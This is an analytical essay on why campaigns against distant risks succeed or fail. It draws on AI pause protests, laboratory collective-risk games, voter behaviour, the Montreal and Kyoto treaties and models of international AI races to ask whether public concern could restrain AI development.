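People who worry about AI have mostly relied on public statements. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the companies went on training larger models.

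The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its supporters included Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and more than 100,000 people signed within weeks. The idea appealed to people with little else in common, but the statement was addressed to nobody in particular, and no government has adopted the prohibition.

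PauseAI, a protest group that started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe. Its demonstrations have usually drawn dozens of people. A narrower campaign in Britain got further. In 2025, PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise by releasing a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before publishing proper safety information about it. About 60 people protested outside the company's London office in June, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter making the same complaint. Google said it had kept its commitments. The campaign gave politicians a specific complaint, which is easier to support than a halt to the whole industry, but it didn't stop the model.

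Stop AI, a more confrontational American group, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of its members. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but neither company stopped work. Nobody has measured whether such protests make the moderate groups more popular, as Just Stop Oil's may have done, or reduce support for the cause.

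In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in 2023, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that in February it had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had built its reputation on safety, so it had more to lose from the accusation than most of its rivals.

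Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The timing alone can't show that the statement contributed. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and many of the company's employees were worried too. No outsider can enforce the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

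### Remembering only the successes

Anyone who learns about protest from Wyhl and the landmine treaty will overestimate how often it works, because few people write books about campaigns that failed. In 1923, for example, when cars were killing many children, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited its speed to 25 miles an hour. The car industry campaigned against the measure and voters rejected it by a wide margin, as Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008).

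*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back a technology, because unbuilt technologies leave few traces. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began.

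The list is better evidence that technologies are not inevitable than that campaigns can stop them. Its cases have many causes, including cost, bureaucratic rivalry and legal uncertainty, and public pressure or moral concern seems to have been decisive in only a few. Some explanations are also doubtful. The essay suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but batteries were also poor then. Maas says that many of the cases need much more study.

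Estimating a success rate also requires counting failures, and a list of abandoned technologies leaves out failed campaigns like Cincinnati's. The protest database that Gethin and Pons used is fairer because it includes protests whether or not they worked, and most of the protest waves in it changed very little. But it covers only six years in one country, and few of the protests were about technology.

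The essay also lists conditions that seem to have made restraint easier, such as a long and uncertain period of development without a profitable product, and a single institution in charge. AI meets neither condition, since companies in several countries already sell it. Campaigners who cite the landmine treaty as a model for AI can expect more resistance, because the states that care most about AI are much like those that refused to give up mines.

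### Successes that did harm

A campaign can also win and leave people worse off. Critics say the movement against nuclear power did this, because many countries that closed or cancelled reactors burned more coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that closing reactors in Germany after the Fukushima accident in Japan led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.

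Campaigners are responsible for only part of this. The German government ordered the closures in 2011, just after the accident. But France kept its reactors after the same accident, so decades of German protest probably explain much of the difference. In the United States, high costs would have prevented many reactors even if nobody had protested. Defenders of the German movement point out that it helped create the Green party and the subsidies that made solar panels cheaper around the world, although a country could have subsidised solar power without closing reactors.

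Campaigners against GM crops have opposed Golden Rice, which is enriched with a source of vitamin A. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because the rice was delayed. Early versions also had technical problems, so opponents did not cause the whole delay.

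The victims in these estimates are hard to identify. A family whose child goes blind from a lack of vitamin A doesn't know that a different rice might have saved her sight, and nobody can tell which deaths came from the coal that replaced a particular reactor. Campaigners therefore hear much less from people who would have benefited from a technology than from people who fear it. A pause on advanced AI could have victims of this kind if it delayed a medical treatment, and the number of people who supported the pause wouldn't show whether it was worth that harm.

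## Why distant risks are harder

It is hard to identify the people who would have benefited from a cancelled technology or the people a precaution saves. This is a particular problem for long-term risks, where prevention requires sacrifices now and any harm would come much later. People have the same reason to leave the work to others as in Olson's theory, and the delay adds further difficulties.

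Many of those who would gain from prevention may be children or not yet born, so they can't vote, strike or give money to a campaign. As *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation on Pro-Environmental* points out, the earlier generation decides alone and later generations can't hold it to account. Ostrom's fishermen had to face their neighbours the next season if they took too much, but people making decisions today don't have to face those who will be born in 2090.

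Successful prevention is also invisible. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more fixing software that stored years as two digits and might have failed in 2000. Very little went wrong, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax. They may have been partly right, since countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, had few failures too. But a politician who pays for prevention always has to justify its cost to voters who can't see the disaster it may have averted.

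Delay also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A council that sets a speed limit too high will see more crashes and can lower it within a year or two. If the damage takes decades to appear, the evidence that would persuade people may arrive too late to be useful.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Researchers have used laboratory games to study how groups deal with a danger they can avoid only together. In the best-known study, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group had paid in €120 by the end, everyone kept the rest of their money. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

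A fair share of the target was €20 each.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | What each player keeps if all pay €20 | What each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, the groups that failed acted sensibly, because preventing the loss cost more than the loss they could expect. When the risk was 90 per cent, the expected return from paying was five times that from not paying, but half the groups still fell short. Those groups had paid in about €113 on average, so they were far from indifferent. A player who hopes that someone else will make up the last few euros can keep a little more money, but if several players do this, the group misses its target and they will probably all lose what they kept.

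Later versions of the game show that such groups can do much better. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, ran it online with groups of four, a fair share of 20 tokens and a 50 per cent risk. When players could pay any whole number from 0 to 4 each round, 91 per cent of groups reached the target. Smaller groups and finer choices may both have helped. Groups did worse when each player had to program a software agent in advance to make the payments. The agents paid in more often but still often missed the target. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that messages between players also improved results by keeping willing players going when the group was behind, though the messages had no effect on committed free riders.

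But in all these games, the players' own money was at stake and they learned the result soon afterwards. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues varied the reward in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013). Groups that reached the target would be rewarded the next day, several weeks later, or over several decades through newly planted trees. Every group playing for trees missed the target, while a delay of several weeks reduced success much less. The trees would mostly benefit other people, so this version combined a long delay with a gift to strangers, as reducing distant risks usually does.

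### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people know there is a dangerous threshold but not where it is.

Participants played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and another €20 that a catastrophe could reduce. Players could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each, representing easy cuts in emissions, and up to ten at €1 each, representing difficult cuts. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could announce their plans but did not have to follow them.

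Without the catastrophe, a selfish player would buy nothing, because even a cheap chip costs 10 cents and returns only 5 to its buyer. The group would earn the most if everyone bought the cheap chips, which each return 50 cents in total, but not the expensive ones, which return less than they cost.

A known threshold of 150 chips changes this. If everyone buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, each player spends €6, gets €7.50 back and finishes with €32.50. A player who then buys one chip fewer saves at most €1 but loses €15.05, because the group has only 149 chips. Once players expect the others to do their part, nobody has a reason to cheat. But they could also get stuck with nobody buying anything and finish with €16 each, so this is a coordination game, in which players need to agree on a plan and trust each other to follow it.

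Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every number equally likely, and the group has 100 chips. One more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 1 per cent of €15, or 15 cents, to its buyer, and the usual 5 cents brings the chip's value to her to 20 cents. An expensive chip costs €1, so she won't buy it. But it is worth €2 to the group, so the group would do best if everyone bought every chip. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

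The calculation also predicts how precise the science has to be. The narrower the range, the more one chip lowers the risk, and an expensive chip becomes worth buying when the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The results fit it well, and Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) summarise them in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

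| Where the threshold could be | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the 150th | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Each row had only ten groups, but the drop is too large to be luck. In the 2012 study, uncertainty about the location of the threshold had this effect, but uncertainty about how much players would lose did not.

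Scientists may be able to narrow the range as a danger gets closer, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through the game would help groups reach the target. They used Milinski's game with 240 people in Australia and told most of them that the target was somewhere between $0 and $240. Judged against a target of $120, 30 per cent of these groups succeeded without a warning, compared with 90 per cent of groups that had known the target from the start. The success rate was 40 per cent with a vague warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, and 70 per cent with a precise one that narrowed it to $108–132. With ten groups of each kind, even the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance, though the precise warning clearly increased what people paid in.

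Ten groups knew almost exactly where the danger was from a precise warning, but only two of them reached $132, the amount that would have made them completely safe. The other eight took a chance, though reaching $132 would have cost each player $22, only $2 more than a fair share of $120.

### Leaving something for the next group

The players in these games could protect themselves by cooperating. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) describes a game without that incentive. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. There was an 80 per cent chance that another group would follow, but players gained nothing by leaving units for it, and anyone who took 20 units instead of a fair 10 earned twice as much.

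Most people were generous anyway, with 68 per cent taking 10 units or fewer. But of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only four survived the first, and none survived to the fourth. A few people usually emptied the pool by taking far too much. These failures therefore don't show that most people in the groups didn't care about the future.

Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, the middle one of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived to the end of the game. Much of this is because median voting needs only a majority of cooperators. If 68 per cent of people are cooperators, a random group of five has about a 15 per cent chance of being all cooperators, but about an 81 per cent chance of including at least three. It therefore takes three greedy players to ruin the pool under median voting, when one can be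 enough without a vote. Voting also meant that players no longer had to fear that others would take what they had left, and the share of cooperators rose to 88 per cent.

The vote worked only if it bound everyone. In another version, three players followed the median of their own votes and the other two took as much as they liked. Simulations based on players' decisions suggest that 1.5 per cent of pools would survive 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 per cent under the full one. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which bound only some countries. Voting was also less effective when preserving the pool required more restraint. Each time the researchers cut the amount a group could safely take by ten units, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points.

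Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, combined this game with an uncertain threshold. The safe limit was 40 units, but some groups knew only that it was between 30 and 50. With voting, groups left enough for the next group 88 per cent of the time when they knew the limit and 85 per cent of the time when they didn't. Without voting, the figures were 17 and 23 per cent. These results are more encouraging than Barrett and Dannenberg's, but players could earn a bonus of at most $1, so being generous cost them little.

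Other researchers have tried different remedies. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that letting players punish others in their own generation partly restored cooperation. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that people generally left more for the next group when they had a 50 per cent chance of being in it themselves.

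These experiments support the view that institutions, more than indifference, determine whether people protect the future. But most countries make decisions very differently from median voting. Citizens usually elect representatives, and Balmford and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which electing representatives reduced cooperation. A country's voters, like the three players in the partial vote, also can't bind everyone whose choices matter, because they have no power over people abroad.

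### What voters reward

Elections give some evidence of how people treat prevention outside the laboratory. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American spending on natural disasters with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. At that rate, moving $100 million from relief to preparation would prevent about $1.5 billion of damage, but it would probably lose the president's party votes.

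The $15 figure is uncertain because the government doesn't choose at random where to spend money on preparation. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15. Even at $4, the government would be spending too little. But the same work disputes the idea that voters are to blame, and suggests that legislators favour relief because they assume the public does.

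Both findings could be right. People may value preparation when asked about it but overlook it when they vote, because they receive relief payments directly and can easily miss a stronger culvert. Similarly, most Americans call AI regulation urgent when a pollster names it, but hardly any mention it unprompted. If voters do overlook preparation, a politician who prepares for disasters needs to make the work visible, for example by publishing a list of the streets that would have flooded without it.

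Voters may also have good reasons to prefer benefits that come soon. In *Why do citizens discount the future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews tested whether people prefer earlier benefits because they care less about the future or because they doubt that later benefits will arrive. They asked Americans about a reform that would impose costs now to prevent a crisis in a government programme. Some read that the crisis was five years away, and others read that it was 40. In a summary on the political science website Good Authority, they report that support was nearly 20 per cent higher when the benefits were five years away, mainly because people weren't sure they would ever see the more distant benefits.

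Even someone who cares about the distant future as much as the present could doubt that a programme will last long enough to deliver what it promises. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a future government will cancel the programme or spend its money on something else, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting five years but only a 45 per cent chance of lasting 40. That person should therefore value a benefit promised in 40 years about half as much as the same benefit promised in five.

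Jacobs and Matthews later argued in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017) that support for this kind of investment depends on whether the institutions in charge make the promised benefits credible. Impatience itself may be fairly weak. In the experiment reported in *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, people chose between policies that differed in several ways at once and showed only a slight preference for quicker rewards.

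Distrust of government matters for the claim that apathy causes weak policy on distant risks. Telling people that future generations matter won't help much if they already think so but expect the government to waste the money meant to protect them. In that case, a campaign would do better to propose something hard to undo, such as an independent inspector with its own budget. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI, but the many American voters who doubt that their government can regulate it properly would be a natural audience.

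### Ozone and carbon

Two international treaties show how much the success of collective action depends on the details of the problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has almost stopped making CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified it, Canada left, and global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

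In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared what the two treaties offered the United States, using Environmental Protection Agency estimates for Montreal and economists' estimates for Kyoto.

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | A small number of chemical companies, of which DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | Nearly everyone who burns coal, oil or gas |
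| Substitutes | Available within a few years | Expensive in 1997 |
| Countries that stayed out | Members stopped trading CFCs and some related products with them | No trade penalty |
| Estimated cost to the US | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Estimated benefit to the US | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if the US acted alone | $1,363 billion | About zero |

On these figures, the United States would have gained a great deal from giving up CFCs even if no other country had, and it had nothing to gain by leaving the work to others. Under Kyoto, it would have paid far more than it got back, partly because the treaty put no limits on China and India and so would have done little to slow warming. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists value lives and the distant future, and many economists now think climate change will do more damage than these models assumed. But the gap is so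 wide that even a large correction wouldn't close it.

The benefits of the Montreal Protocol were distant too. Most of the $3,575 billion came from preventing skin cancers over the following century or more, many of them in people not yet born in 1987. Delay alone therefore doesn't stop countries from cooperating, but it is more likely to when prevention is expensive and a country can't protect itself by acting first.

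The Montreal Protocol's trade rules were aimed at countries that might have preferred to let others pay. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of trade restrictions made staying out of the treaty unattractive once enough countries had joined. From 1990, a fund also paid poorer countries' extra costs. The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty for missing a target was a stricter target in the next period, which a country could escape by refusing to take part in that period.

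Public concern helped save the ozone layer, mostly early on and in the United States. After the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974, many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, manufacturers changed their products, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The public was less worried in Britain and France, and their governments resisted international limits for years. American companies that already faced rules at home, and expected more, had a reason to want their foreign competitors to face them too. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which focused attention on the problem during the negotiations.

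A lack of public concern can't explain why Kyoto did so much worse, because polls usually found that most Americans supported it. Months before the treaty existed, the Senate had nevertheless voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. Americans could support Kyoto without giving anything up, whereas the companies and workers who stood to lose from it had every reason to tell their senators. With only two treaties that differ in so many ways, we can't tell which difference mattered most, but the comparison makes it unlikely that a more worried public would have been enough.

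### Does AI resemble ozone or carbon?

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) mentions in passing that the spread of AI, like climate change and pandemics, is the kind of problem Milinski's game represents. However, nobody has run one of these games with rules designed to imitate AI development.

If AI has a dangerous threshold, people know much less about where it is than about where climate thresholds are. Several AI companies have published capability levels at which they promise stricter precautions. But the companies chose these levels themselves, and developers could lose control of a system before reaching them, long afterwards, or never. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that a general fear of crossing a threshold won't restrain rivals when its location is this uncertain. Tests that identified dangerous systems much more precisely might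 restrain them.

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* distinguishes uncertainty that shrinks as science advances from uncertainty that people create on purpose because they benefit from public confusion. Language models may add to the second kind, since the misinformation they produce can be harder to detect than misinformation written by people. A company that wanted to avoid regulation could do so by prolonging the debate about the threshold, without having to prove its systems safe.

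AI looks more like ozone in having few producers. Few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips that come mostly from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that this concentration makes chips practical for governments to monitor and restrict. Governments could also refuse to sell chips to a country that stayed outside an agreement, much like Montreal's trade penalty.

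AI differs from CFCs in how easily companies could switch to a substitute. DuPont could sell a different coolant, and CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fall back on, and their customers pay largely for the same general ability that worries people. Anyone can also copy a model once its developer has released it, which was never possible with a refrigerator factory.

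People also disagree about whether the danger is distant. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicted AI systems surpassing humans within about three years. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that the largest effects would take decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly.

If Kokotajlo is closer to the truth, some of the difficulties in this section disappear. Today's voters would be protecting themselves rather than their grandchildren, like the players in Chang and colleagues' experiment who might be in the next group. But they would also have very little time to act. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning, even though the chemicals involved had cheap substitutes. People also may not believe warnings that the danger is close, as Menon and Zhang's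 experiment with forecasts of job losses suggested.

### Could rivalry defeat an engaged public?

Many people who favour faster development, and some who don't, think public apathy is irrelevant because competition would push AI forward anyway. Their best argument applies even if the public is fully informed and cares a great deal. If American voters forced their companies to stop, Chinese companies would carry on, so the danger would hardly fall and the United States would have less influence over how the technology develops. Voters who understood this would not ask for a halt.

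The argument applies to companies too. A chief executive who delays a model for six months to test it may lose customers and staff to a rival that doesn't, leaving the public with the rival's less carefully tested model. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. Adding more teams, or more hostility between them, could increase the danger. Letting the teams know more about each other's progress could also increase it, since a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to skip precautions. A different kind of information, about where the danger lies, helped players in the laboratory games.

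Rivals have a reason to stop if they think the danger is real and expect others to stop too. For example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if two countries both build a very powerful AI system, 18 per cent if only one does, and 2 per cent if neither does. Suppose also that each government would accept up to 5 extra percentage points of risk to get ahead of the other or to avoid falling behind.

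If its rival is building, a government that stops lowers the risk by only 2 points and suffers a loss it counts as 5 points, so it does better to build. The argument from competition describes this case. But if its rival has stopped, a government that builds raises the risk by 16 points for a lead worth only 5, so it does better to stop. The two countries are therefore in a coordination game, like Barrett and Dannenberg's players with a known threshold. With these numbers, a government should stop unless it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly building is more than about 79 per cent, so inspections wouldn't have to be perfect.

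The result changes if both governments think the risks are a tenth as large. Building alone then adds only 1.6 points of risk for the same lead, so each government builds regardless of what the other does, although both would be slightly better off if neither built. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly argue, without using these numbers, that if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of a race believe, the race is also dangerous enough that each side should prefer to cooperate.

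Whether competition between countries would defeat an engaged public depends on how dangerous leaders in each country believe AI is. In a democracy, public attention could influence those beliefs if it focused on the danger from AI. But a public that mainly feared China would increase the value each government puts on being ahead and make an agreement harder. Chinese citizens have fewer ways to put pressure on their government, so much would depend on whether Chinese leaders saw losing control of AI as a threat to themselves. Rival governments have made arms agreements when both were frightened enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis.

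Rivalry between countries could explain why a government won't halt AI development, since a halt would let a competitor catch up, but it doesn't explain why a government fails to make companies report serious accidents or protect their models from theft. Reporting an accident takes little time, and a country worried about China has especially strong reason to stop Chinese spies from stealing its best model. Where these rules are missing, the cause must be something other than foreign competition, such as lobbying, a divided legislature or a lack of public demand.
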